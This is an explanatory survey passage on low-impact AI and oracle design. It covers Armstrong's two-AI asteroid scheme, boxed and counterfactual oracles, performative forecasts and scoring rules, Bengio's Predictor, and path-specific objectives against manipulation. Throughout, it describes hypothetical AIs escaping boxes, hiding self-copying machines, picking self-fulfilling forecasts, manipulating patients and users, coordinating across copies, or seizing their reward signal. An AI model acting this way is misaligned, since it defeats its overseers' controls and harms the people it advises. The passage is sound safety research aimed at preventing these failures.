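To get better advice than the stand-in would usually give, Armstrong and Levinstein exempt success instead of the message. Suppose an investor wants to know which of 1,000 stocks will rise most in the coming year. If the AI is on, it picks one. If it is off, a program picks one at random. A year later, if the chosen stock has beaten all the others, the investor announces that the advice was good. This announcement is A, and it takes the place of O in the formula:

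R = the maximum, over all V, of |P(V | X, A) − P(V | not-X, A)|

The formula compares a world where the AI picked the winner with a world where the random program got lucky. The investor is rich in both, so the formula doesn't penalize the AI for making the investor rich. It does penalize the AI for anything that would be out of place in the second world, such as a hidden copy of the AI on the stock exchange's computers.

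The random program succeeds 1 time in 1,000. An AI that always picks the winner makes success certain, and its choice carries about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000). Armstrong and Levinstein call such an AI a "probability pump" because it makes an already possible result much more likely.

The formula uses the investor's announcement, A, because it is easier to define than wealth. A would be a dangerous goal, since an AI told to bring it about could fake the announcement or force the investor to make it. But the formula uses A only to select worlds in which the AI was off, where an announcement is a reasonable sign that the advice was good. If the AI forced the announcement, the world would no longer resemble the selected ones.

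Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably likely, and a short calculation shows why. Let E be any disaster. E and A can't both happen more often than E happens, so

P(E | not-X, A) ≤ P(E | not-X) / P(A | not-X)

If success happens by chance 1 time in 1,000, a disaster can be up to 1,000 times as likely among the successes as among all outcomes. The table assumes that the risk of disaster without the AI is one in a billion.

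| Chance of success without the AI | Information in a choice that always succeeds | Highest possible risk of disaster among the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 19.9 bits | 1 in 1,000 |

The penalty keeps the world with the AI close to the worlds where its human stand-in happens to succeed, so it can't make the AI safer than those worlds are. *The AI, the best human advisor* suggests excluding any result with a probability below about 1 in 10,000. Its stand-in is an emulated person who has three weeks to think of a way to make ten million dollars within a year, with a 0.1% chance of success. A commenter noted that this probability trades usefulness against risk, since the plan might make someone rich through a market crash or a civil war.

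The stock example is safer because the AI can choose only from a fixed list and the odds are known exactly. Armstrong therefore came to prefer fixed lists, or a chatbot whose odds a designer could calculate. He also suggested letting people submit answers online. The AI would choose the best one, or a random program would choose if the AI were off.

The method still has gaps. The odds are exactly 1 in 1,000 only if buying a stock on the program's advice doesn't help push it to the top. The formula also leaves out every world where the announcement never comes, so if the AI's pick fails 5% of the time, nothing in R restricts what the AI does in those cases. And the method can't supply an answer that the stand-in had almost no chance of finding, such as a cure for cancer.

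### Half an answer each

Armstrong and Levinstein also tried to get a large effect from AIs that each have a small one. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs aim a laser at it. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. Each AI has to keep its impact low only in worlds where the other is off.

Suppose the laser again has 1,000 positions in each direction, and noise supplies any missing coordinate. If Bob is off, Alice's correct coordinate raises the chance of a hit from one in a million to one in a thousand. This effect is small enough that she gives the coordinate, and Bob gives his for the same reason. In fact both are on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

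Nobody has to deceive Alice to make this work. Her designers can give her a fixed score, C, whenever Bob is on, whatever else happens. If Bob is off only one time in a million, her expected utility is

0.999999 × C + 0.000001 × (her score if Bob is off)

The first term is the same for every plan, so only the second affects her choice. She acts as if Bob were off, even though she knows he almost certainly isn't.

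Alice and Bob can split any yes-or-no answer between them, even though most questions don't have two coordinates to divide. Alice answers an unimportant yes-or-no puzzle that people can't solve and whose two answers are equally likely. Bob says whether the real question has the same answer. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the real question, but the two together give its answer.

A reader commenting on *high impact from low impact* (2015), where Armstrong first described the two AIs, found a loophole in what Alice cares about. In the worlds that affect her choice, the asteroid almost certainly hits Earth, so harm that would come later doesn't count. She could run a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers, taking money only from people who wouldn't ask for it back before the asteroid hit. Since the laser actually deflects the asteroid, the scheme would continue after that date.

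Armstrong himself found what he called a critical flaw. In *high impact from low impact continued*, he pointed out that Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. The fixed score gives her no reason to care what the robot does when Bob is on.

The method fails completely if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other at work, since each would have to explain away what it sees of the other. To fix this, each AI could learn general rules, such as "don't take over the world", in the worlds where the other is off, and then follow them in every world. But the rule "do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if he is on" is also harmless in the worlds where Bob is off. That rule looks contrived to a person, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to define the difference between contrived and natural rules.

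In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015), Armstrong attempted a definition that lets the robot's goals mention only events whose probability changes by less than a factor of 100 when the other AI is on. Alice is enormously more likely to see a second robot if Bob is on, so her robot's goals can't depend on seeing one. Armstrong assumed that the laser would make a collision only about ten times less likely, so the goals can mention a collision. But a hundredfold rise in the risk of nuclear war might be within the limit too. In the comments, he considered lowering the factor to 2 and exempting a later announcement that the asteroid had missed, though he wasn't sure the idea was sound. That would again exempt success from the penalty, with the two AIs as an extra complication.

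Vanessa Kosoy objected to the task itself in a comment on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). She argued that if the designers have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can ask an AI that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, it might make its coordinate "correct" by influencing the world in a way nobody intended.

### One hour in a sealed box

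Christiano's proposal in the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact* exempts the answer by timing instead of by comparing messages:

1. The designers seal the AI in an insulated box and give it a task worth at most 1 point.
2. A random switch decides whether the AI's actions do anything. The penalty compares the world outside the box in the two cases, and covers only the next hour.
3. The AI writes its answer in one small piece of memory.
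4. After 30 minutes, the designers destroy everything in the box except that memory.
5. After an hour, they take out the memory and read it.

People's reactions to the answer don't count toward the penalty. The AI could still try to hide small machines that would wait an hour before taking over the world. Christiano thought the AI would struggle to get them out of the box without causing a foreseeable effect in the meantime.

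Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure added anything, since a designer could instead give the AI a goal that ignores everything after the first hour, limit its answer to a fixed number of bits and blow up the computer. He wanted an example where these precautions would fail and Christiano's version would succeed.

Christiano replied with the example of an AI that has an hour to maximise the chance of a reward signal. It might break out of the box and kill everyone to secure the signal. The AI could do this within the hour, so a short horizon doesn't prevent it, but the penalty does because escaping changes the world outside. He described the penalty as a formal version of "stay in the box". The penalty therefore adds protection only if the AI could escape before the designers destroy it.

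The answer could still be malicious, and Christiano was very sceptical that anyone could prevent that. Another participant saw no reason why an AI would give a malicious answer if its objective covered only the next hour. This seems right if a program inside the box can score the answer before anyone reads it, for example by checking a proof. But if the score depends on whether the doctor's patient survives, the AI has an incentive to influence what the doctor does after reading the answer. Counterfactual oracles are meant to remove that incentive.

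The box also makes the oracle less useful. One commenter pointed out that the oracle can't look anything up or borrow computing power during the hour. Christiano himself doubted that designers could define "inside the box" for an AI, or even "the next hour".

### Pink cars and self-copying paint

The problem extends beyond messages, because any AI that does a useful job has consequences its users want. Suppose an AI's job is to paint cars pink. If the penalty counts the owners noticing the colour, the AI has a reason to interfere with their eyesight. If the designer exempts everything that follows from the cars being pink, the AI can use paint made of self-copying machines without penalty, because their spread also follows from the paint being on the cars. Exempting O likewise leaves the machines' spread unpenalised if the message contains instructions for building them.

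The size of a consequence doesn't show whether people would accept it. A cure for cancer would raise the world's population and cut hospitals' income, which people would accept. They wouldn't accept a radioactive leak from a power station that an AI was shutting down, even if it affected only one town.

A designer might instead exempt the usual consequences of a task from the penalty and count the rest. Nearly every way of painting a car pink lets the owner notice, so that effect would be exempt, while self-copying machines would be penalized because very few ways involve them. But if 90 of the 100 ways to shut down the power station release some radioactivity, a leak would also be exempt, and the AI would have no reason to look for one of the ten clean methods.

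The result also depends on how the designer counts methods of painting cars. If "use ordinary paint" counts as one method and each of a million designs for a self-copying machine counts as another, most methods involve self-copying machines. To count sensibly, the designer has to decide which differences between methods matter, which was the original problem.

Someone may therefore have to say that noticing is fine and copying is not, which is a judgement about what people want. Listing the exempt effects might not take long for a single job. The designer of a cancer cure could exempt patients feeling better, more people being alive and hospitals earning less, and penalise everything else. If the designer forgets an item, the AI will often be too cautious, although with some baselines it might try to offset the forgotten effect. An AI that plans across several jobs would have a reason to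 persuade its designers to exempt more. For an oracle, the list would have to change with every question.

### Flagging large effects for review

Lindner and colleagues proposed that an impact measure that can't distinguish good effects from bad ones could still serve as an alarm. The AI would list the large effects it expects from a plan, in order of size, and people would decide which to allow. For the cancer cure, they would approve the rise in population and reject a plan that also made the patients infertile.

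The measure is then easier to design because it doesn't have to represent what people want, but it must flag every effect they would consider large. A false alarm only takes up the reviewers' time, though that time could run out quickly. In Yudkowsky's example, ten checkers could handle 440 warnings a day.

For an oracle, review has a further difficulty, because the list of effects is itself a message from the oracle. If the oracle in Wedrifid's example warned the researchers that its "yes" would lead to a new energy technology, they would learn more from the warning than from the answer. The warning would also be longer than "yes" or "no", so the oracle would have more room to influence the people checking its work.

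## Answers scored only when nobody reads them

Designers can accept that an oracle's answers change the world and try to remove its incentive to influence how they do so, instead of exempting the answers or reviewing their effects. Rewarding accuracy doesn't remove that incentive, because a forecast can change the event it is about. An oracle may therefore be able to raise its score by making the event easier to predict.

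### Forecasts that make themselves true

Researchers call forecasts of this kind performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that publishing such a forecast can make it wrong or make it come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes the probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

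f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper publishes 30%, the actual probability is about 25%, and if it publishes 80%, the actual probability is about 82%. But if it publishes 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual probability equals the forecast. These three forecasts are fixed points (f(p) = p), meaning they are still correct once people have read them. An oracle instructed to be accurate could choose any of them, though the bank's customers would much prefer 10% to 90%.

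At least one fixed point exists whenever the actual probability changes continuously with the forecast. If people react abruptly, there may be none. Suppose a disease outbreak has an 80% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts, and the government acts only on forecasts above 50%. Any forecast up to 50% is then too low, and any higher forecast is too high.

### Why accuracy favours extreme forecasts

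Designers can reward a forecaster with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average score for reporting one's real estimate. One example is the quadratic rule

S = 1 − 2(F − p)²

where F is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule encourages honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the event. Most research on scoring rules assumes this, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). The next table applies the rule to the bank, where the assumption is false.

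| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The oracle scores highest by announcing that a run is certain, although this announcement causes a run only 94.6% of the time. The 60% forecast is completely accurate but has the lowest score in the table, because an event close to a coin toss is hard to predict. The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, has a similar effect. Its best forecast is about 97%, which makes the actual probability about 94%.

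Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations of 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10. For comparison, two forecasts that are each certain of a different outcome are 1.41 apart.

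A better scoring rule solves only part of the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues could design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they liked. But these rules penalize an error near one probability vastly more than the same error near another, and they still give the oracle an incentive to choose either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but in a model that also includes audits.

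Accuracy may also be the wrong target. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that one can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. An example is a forecast that a run is 90% likely, followed by the run.

One remedy is to stop the oracle from counting its own influence when it chooses a forecast. Suppose its designers publish a forecast, observe how often runs follow, train the oracle to predict that frequency, and publish again. If the first forecast is 20%, the next ones fall to 15.8%, 12.9% and 11.3%, approaching 10%. If the first is 70%, the next ones rise to 71.8% and 73.8%, approaching 90%.

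*Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that such retraining settles on a single stable point if the scoring formula is well behaved and outcomes aren't too sensitive to the forecast. The bank's customers are too sensitive, because when the forecast is near 60%, each extra point adds about 1.2 points to the actual probability. The final forecast therefore depends on the first one. Oesterheld and colleagues think an oracle trained like this would probably be safer, because it doesn't choose between fixed points to serve a goal. But if the bank's first forecast is 70%, retraining still moves it to 90%, even though nobody intended that.

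### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring the oracle only on answers that nobody reads. They assume the worst about it. It is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and it would earn the highest possible reward by escaping. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, F, and the oracle writes an answer, o.
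2. A random event, E, decides whether to erase the answer.
3. If it doesn't, the designers switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. If it does, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here R is the reward (not the impact measure), S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if E erases the answer and 0 otherwise.

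Suppose E erases one answer in 100, and the bank has a 20% chance of a run if nobody reads a forecast. The oracle gets no reward for the other 99 answers, whatever it wrote, so its expected reward is 0.01 times its expected score when the answer is erased.

| Answer | Expected score if nobody reads it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.0060 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.0066 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.0068 |
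| 90% | −0.30 | −0.0030 |
| 100% | −0.60 | −0.0060 |

The oracle answers 20%. The forecast of 100%, which had the highest score when people read it, now has the lowest. The readers' reaction, f(p), doesn't affect the score, because the oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer. An answer designed to get the oracle released scores nothing if people read it, and probably scores lower than an honest forecast if they don't.

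The erasure chance multiplies every reward by the same amount, so lowering it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 wouldn't change the oracle's answer. But an oracle that learns by trial and error gets feedback only from erased answers. At 1 in 100, it has to answer about 10,000 questions to get 100 scores.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read its forecast, each company made a fixed profit. If people read it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the trained network predicted 6, and publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. It had learned to predict profits without accounting for its own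 influence, as intended, though it was too simple to have learned a more sophisticated strategy.

The design also requires that the automatic scorer be impossible to manipulate and that the oracle pursue only the reward in the formula. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the second condition, arguing that a capable AI trained with rewards may work out that its reward is a number in a computer's memory and try to control that number directly. Such an oracle might try to persuade readers to change its recorded reward after the designers had switched that reward off. The formula gives it no reason to do this, but training might not produce an oracle that pursues exactly what the formula measures.

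### A world without readers

The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but its users do read it. When the newspaper publishes 20%, the probability of a run falls to 15.8%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world. He gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. She wants to know how likely success is once they have read it.

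For warnings, though, it can be useful to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. In the outbreak example, no published forecast can come true. A counterfactual oracle reports 80%, the chance that applies if nobody reads a forecast. The government acts on that warning, which lowers the chance to 10% and makes the forecast both useful and wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about asking an oracle to identify future risks, where people want predictions that help them prevent what is predicted.

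That paper also proposes a version in which the erasures happen only in an imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so the designers never have to throw away a real answer. But the oracle's forecast then depends on how well its model describes a situation that never occurs, and the designers have no erased answers to check it against.

Questions about advice are harder. If the doctor from the earlier example asks whether her patient will survive, a counterfactual oracle gives the 65% chance that applies without its help, which doesn't tell her what to prescribe. Armstrong, in *AI safety*, a set of lecture slides, adds a second condition to the reward:

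R = I_E × I_A × S(F, o)

The oracle now estimates the patient's chance of survival given that nobody reads its answer and the patient receives treatment A. It answers a second question about treatment B in the same way. If the doctor tosses a coin to choose the treatment whenever the answers are erased, each treatment comes up often enough to score both estimates. An oracle that assigns a 95% probability to A being the right treatment would answer 87.5% for A and 42.5% for B, so the doctor would choose A.

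This works because the doctor might have prescribed either treatment without the oracle. It fails for a drug that only the oracle could invent. When E erases the recipe, nobody reads it or makes the drug, so there is no result to score. For the same reason, the method can't score the effects of following an oracle's advice across a whole economy. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the quality of the answers people read is limited by how well the unread ones are scored.

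The design also doesn't limit what happens on the other 99 occasions. If a scorer can check the answer that leads to Wedrifid's new energy technology, a counterfactual oracle has a strong incentive to get it right, and the technology follows as before. The measured impact can be just as large, even though the oracle didn't choose its answer to bring this about. Effects the oracle didn't aim for may be less worrying, since a clever system isn't searching for the worst of them, but they still affect people.

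### When one oracle's answer reaches another

Suppose E erases the newspaper's forecast and the editor asks a second copy of the oracle the same question. Readers will probably see the second answer, so the first copy's score still depends on what happens when a forecast is published. The first copy's expected score on these occasions is about 0.73 if both copies always answer 20% and about 0.89 if both always answer 100%, so the oracle is again rewarded for predicting a run with certainty.

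The copies don't need to communicate for this to happen, because they run the same program and training that rewards one for answering 100% changes both. A copy that treated the other's answer as fixed would not have this incentive when it answers, but it would still be predicting a world that contains the other copy's forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. They allow many questions to share one erasure, with the scores added together, because people then read either all the answers or none. A newspaper can follow this rule but can't make its competitors follow it. If every newspaper has its own oracle, people can still read the other forecasts when one is erased. The same erasure would have to cover every oracle whose forecasts might affect the bank.

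### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer and scores the oracle on what happens next. Its safety depends on a short list, L, of permitted answers, none of which should be able to get the oracle released. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". Designers could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

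For a question about which stock will do best next week, they suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of stocks on the list and r(o) is the chosen stock's rank at the end of the week. With 1,000 stocks, the best one earns 1, the 101st earns 0.9 and the worst earns 0.

Because people act on the answer before the oracle gets its reward, this design can handle some requests for advice that the counterfactual oracle can't. Suppose a foundation wants advice on which research project to fund. It could fund the oracle's choice and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The foundation's judgement can be entirely subjective.

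But the oracle can again gain by making its answer come true. If naming an obscure company would lead investors to bid its price above all the others, the oracle might name it for that reason. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only "top answer preserving" questions, meaning those whose best answer is the same whether the oracle answers or stays silent. They consider the worst questions those in which naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely. Someone has to recognise these questions in advance, which may require knowing how people will react to every item on the list.

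The reward must also be episodic, so that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately and dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second, as Alice and Bob each gave part of an asteroid's coordinates, but the two halves could form a message that gets both oracles released. The designers can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half before they run the second oracle, unless the first half is meaningless without the second and so can't be checked.

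### A predictor without goals

Both designs assume that the oracle pursues reward, and they prevent it from gaining reward by influencing people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes building a system that has no goals, called a Scientist AI. One part suggests explanations of the observed data and gives each a probability. The other uses these explanations to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. As computing power increases, the estimates should approach the probabilities that follow from the data and the system's starting assumptions, so the training target is a fixed mathematical quantity rather than a result in the world.

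*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for training such a system, called the Predictor. It learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers may not reward it, correct it or choose between versions of it based on the effects of its published answers. The data also distinguish facts from claims. If a bank's chairman says the bank is safe, the data record that he said so, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the bank is safe. This distinction is meant to stop the Predictor from copying the aims of the people whose words it learns from.

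According to Heitzig, some earlier work on Scientist AI suggested asking only counterfactual questions. Bengio and colleagues instead let the Predictor estimate the effects of its own published answers. The Predictor treats publication as an outside intervention, so in the bank example it can estimate f(p), the actual probability of a run if the newspaper publishes the forecast p. There is only one correct f, even though it has three fixed points.

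A separate program, the Scaffold, then selects what to publish, using written rules that people can inspect. For the bank, a rule that prefers the fixed point with the least predicted harm would select 10%. If there is no fixed point, the Scaffold can search for the forecast with the smallest error, which is 50% in the outbreak example. The government wouldn't act on that forecast, so the chance of an outbreak would stay at 80%. The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 80% is further from the truth once published, but it prevents most outbreaks, so the Scaffold would need a rule about harm as well as one about consistency.

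The Guardrail withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far above the odds with no answer. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% with no forecast, which is odds of 0.25. Publishing a forecast of 90% raises the odds to 9, which is 36 times as high, while publishing a forecast of 10% lowers them to 0.11. A Guardrail that lets the odds double at most would block the 90% forecast and allow the 10% one. This is close to an impact measure whose baseline is giving no answer, except that it counts only increases in harms somebody has specified. Designers therefore still have to list harms, but they can describe them in ordinary language and use the Predictor to determine which answers would cause them.

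Heitzig worries that any choice between fixed points, even by the Scaffold, gives a capable system something to influence. He proposes publishing a range instead, calculated by a rule that leaves nothing to choose. The range runs from the probability without an answer to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach, under certain conditions, including that people don't react more extremely to a range than to the numbers in it. For the bank, the range is 10% to 20%, or 70% to 90% if the chance of a run without a forecast is 70%.

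The rule can give awkward results. In one version of the startup example, the fixed points are 10%, 80% and 90%, and the chance of success without an answer is 40%. The smallest set of answers that satisfies Heitzig's definition contains everything from 10% to about 26% and scattered values up to 40%, but not 80% or 90%. A variant that includes all three fixed points covers 10% to 90%, a range too wide to give the founder much information. Designers have to choose between the original definition and the variant in advance.

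Bengio and colleagues' main safety result sets an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training scores, before training favours any of them, and the factor by which training could increase that share. As an illustration, if the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, and nothing in training rewards this.

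That argument covers harms that need many coordinated errors. It doesn't cover a bank run, which one badly chosen forecast could start, so the Scaffold's rules have to prevent that. The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, the safety of agents built around the Predictor, or multiple Predictors whose answers affect one another. The method for separating facts from claims is so far a list of requirements without a finished algorithm. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with other, partly independent controls, so that catching a harm doesn't depend on one system's estimate.

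## Telling information from manipulation

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, but its designers also can't reward it for helping those readers. The designers might prefer to penalize only manipulation. A doctor who explains a diagnosis changes what her patient believes and does, and so does a salesman who frightens him into buying a useless cure. To penalize the salesman but not the doctor, the designers would need to define the difference between informing and manipulating.

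### Three true answers

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) counts a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so informing people means adding to their true beliefs. Persuasion changes their attitudes or behaviour, whether or not they learn anything. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures these changes separately from the manipulative cues in a model's messages.

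In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) say that an agent influences something intentionally if it affects that thing and has an incentive to do so. They call part of the world manipulable if intentional influence on it can easily cause harm. Manipulating people would then mean intentionally changing a manipulable part of their minds, such as their preferences.

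Suppose that, of every 100 people with a heart condition, 80 are alive after five years without treatment, 84 if they take tablets and 90 if they have an operation. Two of the 100 who have the operation die within a month, and nobody on tablets dies that early. A patient asks an oracle how the treatments compare, and the oracle can answer in only one sentence.

| The oracle's answer | The patient's choice |
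|---|---|
| "The operation halves the risk of dying within five years." | Operation |
| "Two in 100 patients die within a month of the operation, and none do on tablets." | Tablets |
| "Four in five people are alive after five years without treatment." | No treatment |

All of these sentences are true, so a rule against false statements permits them. Whether they inform a patient or give him a false belief depends on what he infers from them. If he reads that the operation halves the risk, he might imagine a fall from 80% to 40% when the risk falls from 20% to 10%.

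Whether the sentence about early deaths persuades him depends on what he would have done without it. It changes his choice if he was about to book the operation, but not if he was going to take the tablets anyway.

Farquhar and colleagues' test depends on the oracle's incentives. If a hospital rewards the oracle for every operation that patients book, the oracle has an incentive to write "halves the risk" because of the phrase's effect on the patient. An oracle rewarded only for accuracy might write the same words without that incentive, so nobody could tell the two oracles apart by reading the answer.

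Giving all the figures would be better than any one of these sentences. But real treatments come with hundreds of figures, and their order and emphasis can still sway a patient.

### Cutting one path to the reward

Farquhar and colleagues try to remove an agent's incentive to manipulate people without deciding what those people ought to want. They draw the agent's situation as a graph whose arrows show what affects what.

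Suppose the oracle's reward is the patient's rating of its help, out of 10. One path runs from the answer to his beliefs about the treatments, then to which treatment he takes, and then to the rating. Another runs through his preferences, such as how much he minds surgery, which affect both which treatment he takes and how he rates the help. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. This oracle may therefore have an incentive to change what the patient wants.

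Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is manipulable and designers would also struggle to write a reward for it. Political beliefs are one example, since ranking them might be unethical as well as difficult. For the oracle, the designer marks the patient's preferences as delicate and cuts the path through them. The score for an action becomes

Score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

Here a is the action, U is the total reward, Z is the delicate state, and ā is a default action, such as an empty output. Z_ā is the value Z would have had after the default action. The oracle calculates the consequences of its real answer using the preferences the patient would have had without that answer. The ratings below are invented.

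| Answer | Rating with the preferences the answer produces | Rating with the preferences he would have had after an empty output |
|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 7 | 6 |
| A frightening story about a man who put off surgery | 9 | 4 |

An ordinary oracle tells the patient the story because it leaves him desperate for an operation and delighted to get one. If his preferences had stayed the same, the story would only have left him badly informed. The path-specific oracle compares 6 with 4 and gives him the figures. Reading them also changes his preferences a little, because he comes to care more about living longer. An impact measure that covered preferences would penalise this change, but it doesn't affect the path-specific oracle's score.

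In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it takes the long way. In a version where the path-specific agent acted at random 10% of the time, it had no incentive to push anyone, but it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then responded to the cleared path by taking the short way.

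They also tested the method on simulated recommender systems, programs that choose what to show people. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and the recommender earned a point for each click. When the researchers cut the path through preferences, users' preferences drifted more slowly and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. The results were similar whether the researchers estimated users' natural preferences by simulating a recommender that chose at random, applying a simple rule for how tastes change, or freezing tastes at their starting point.

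Preferences still drifted, and even a random recommender caused some drift. Cutting the path makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to do harm. If the articles that most interest a user also radicalise him, a recommender with no incentive to radicalise him may still do so.

Cutting the path through preferences leaves the hospital oracle's incentive intact, because "halves the risk" gets patients to book operations by changing their beliefs. The designer could mark beliefs as delicate too, but then no answer would score higher than an empty output, because the oracle can help patients only by changing what they believe. The designer would therefore have to separate the beliefs an oracle may try to change from those it may not. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to treat as delicate is ethically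 complicated.

### False beliefs, ignorance and harmful truths

Klassen and colleagues extend the idea of side effects to people's knowledge and beliefs. They call a change in either an epistemic side effect if it isn't part of the agent's task. If a robot moves the dishes to another cupboard, their owner now has a false belief about where they are. If it changes a password, the owner no longer knows how to log in.

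True beliefs can do harm as well. In one of their examples, Bob wrongly thinks that a shopping mall is closed and that it would be safe to visit if it were open. It is open, but there is a pandemic. If his virtual assistant tells him only that the mall is open, he may go there and catch the disease.

Klassen and colleagues don't measure beliefs directly. They give the robot a bonus at the end of its task. Without discounting, it is

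Bonus = α × E[V(h, s)]

Here s is the true state of the world, h is everything the person has observed, V is the total reward the person can expect from then on, and α is a weight. E averages over the goals and habits the person might have. The formula needs both h and s because people act on what they have observed, but the results depend on the true state. Moving the person's dishes without their knowledge lowers V, because they will look in the wrong cupboard.

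The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen where a robot cooks a meal and a person comes in afterwards. They compared the bonus with no bonus and with a version of the bonus that assumes the person can see everything. The table shows how many points the person lost because of the robot.

| Situation | No bonus | Bonus that assumes the person sees everything | Full bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
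| The person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The person needs the cooking utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The person needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | Never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A closed cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

With the full bonus, the robot put everything back where the person expected to find it and walked around the sign instead of knocking it over. These are small demonstrations, and the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand.

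The expired food example shows a weakness of the method. The robot prevents the harm by closing the cupboard, so the person never learns there is food inside. A doctor who hid a diagnosis because her patient might react badly would be following the same rule. Klassen and colleagues point out that their method cannot directly penalise false beliefs. If the heart patient's goal is to live as long as possible, a lie that led him to choose the operation would earn the same bonus as telling him it "halves the risk".

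### A penalty on changing people's tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) penalise changes in users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to change those preferences, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

Their method first trains a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network learns to infer users' preferences and to predict how those preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet. The researchers then measure the shift as

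D = Σ_t E[r(u_t, x_t) − r(u_t^safe, x_t)]

Here x_t is the item the user picks at step t, u_t is the user's preferences at that step, and r is how engaging the item is for someone with those preferences. The baseline, u_t^safe, is the preferences the user would have had if their preferences had developed in a way the designer considers safe. If a video scores 8 with the user's current preferences but would have scored 3 with the safe preferences, it adds 5 to D.

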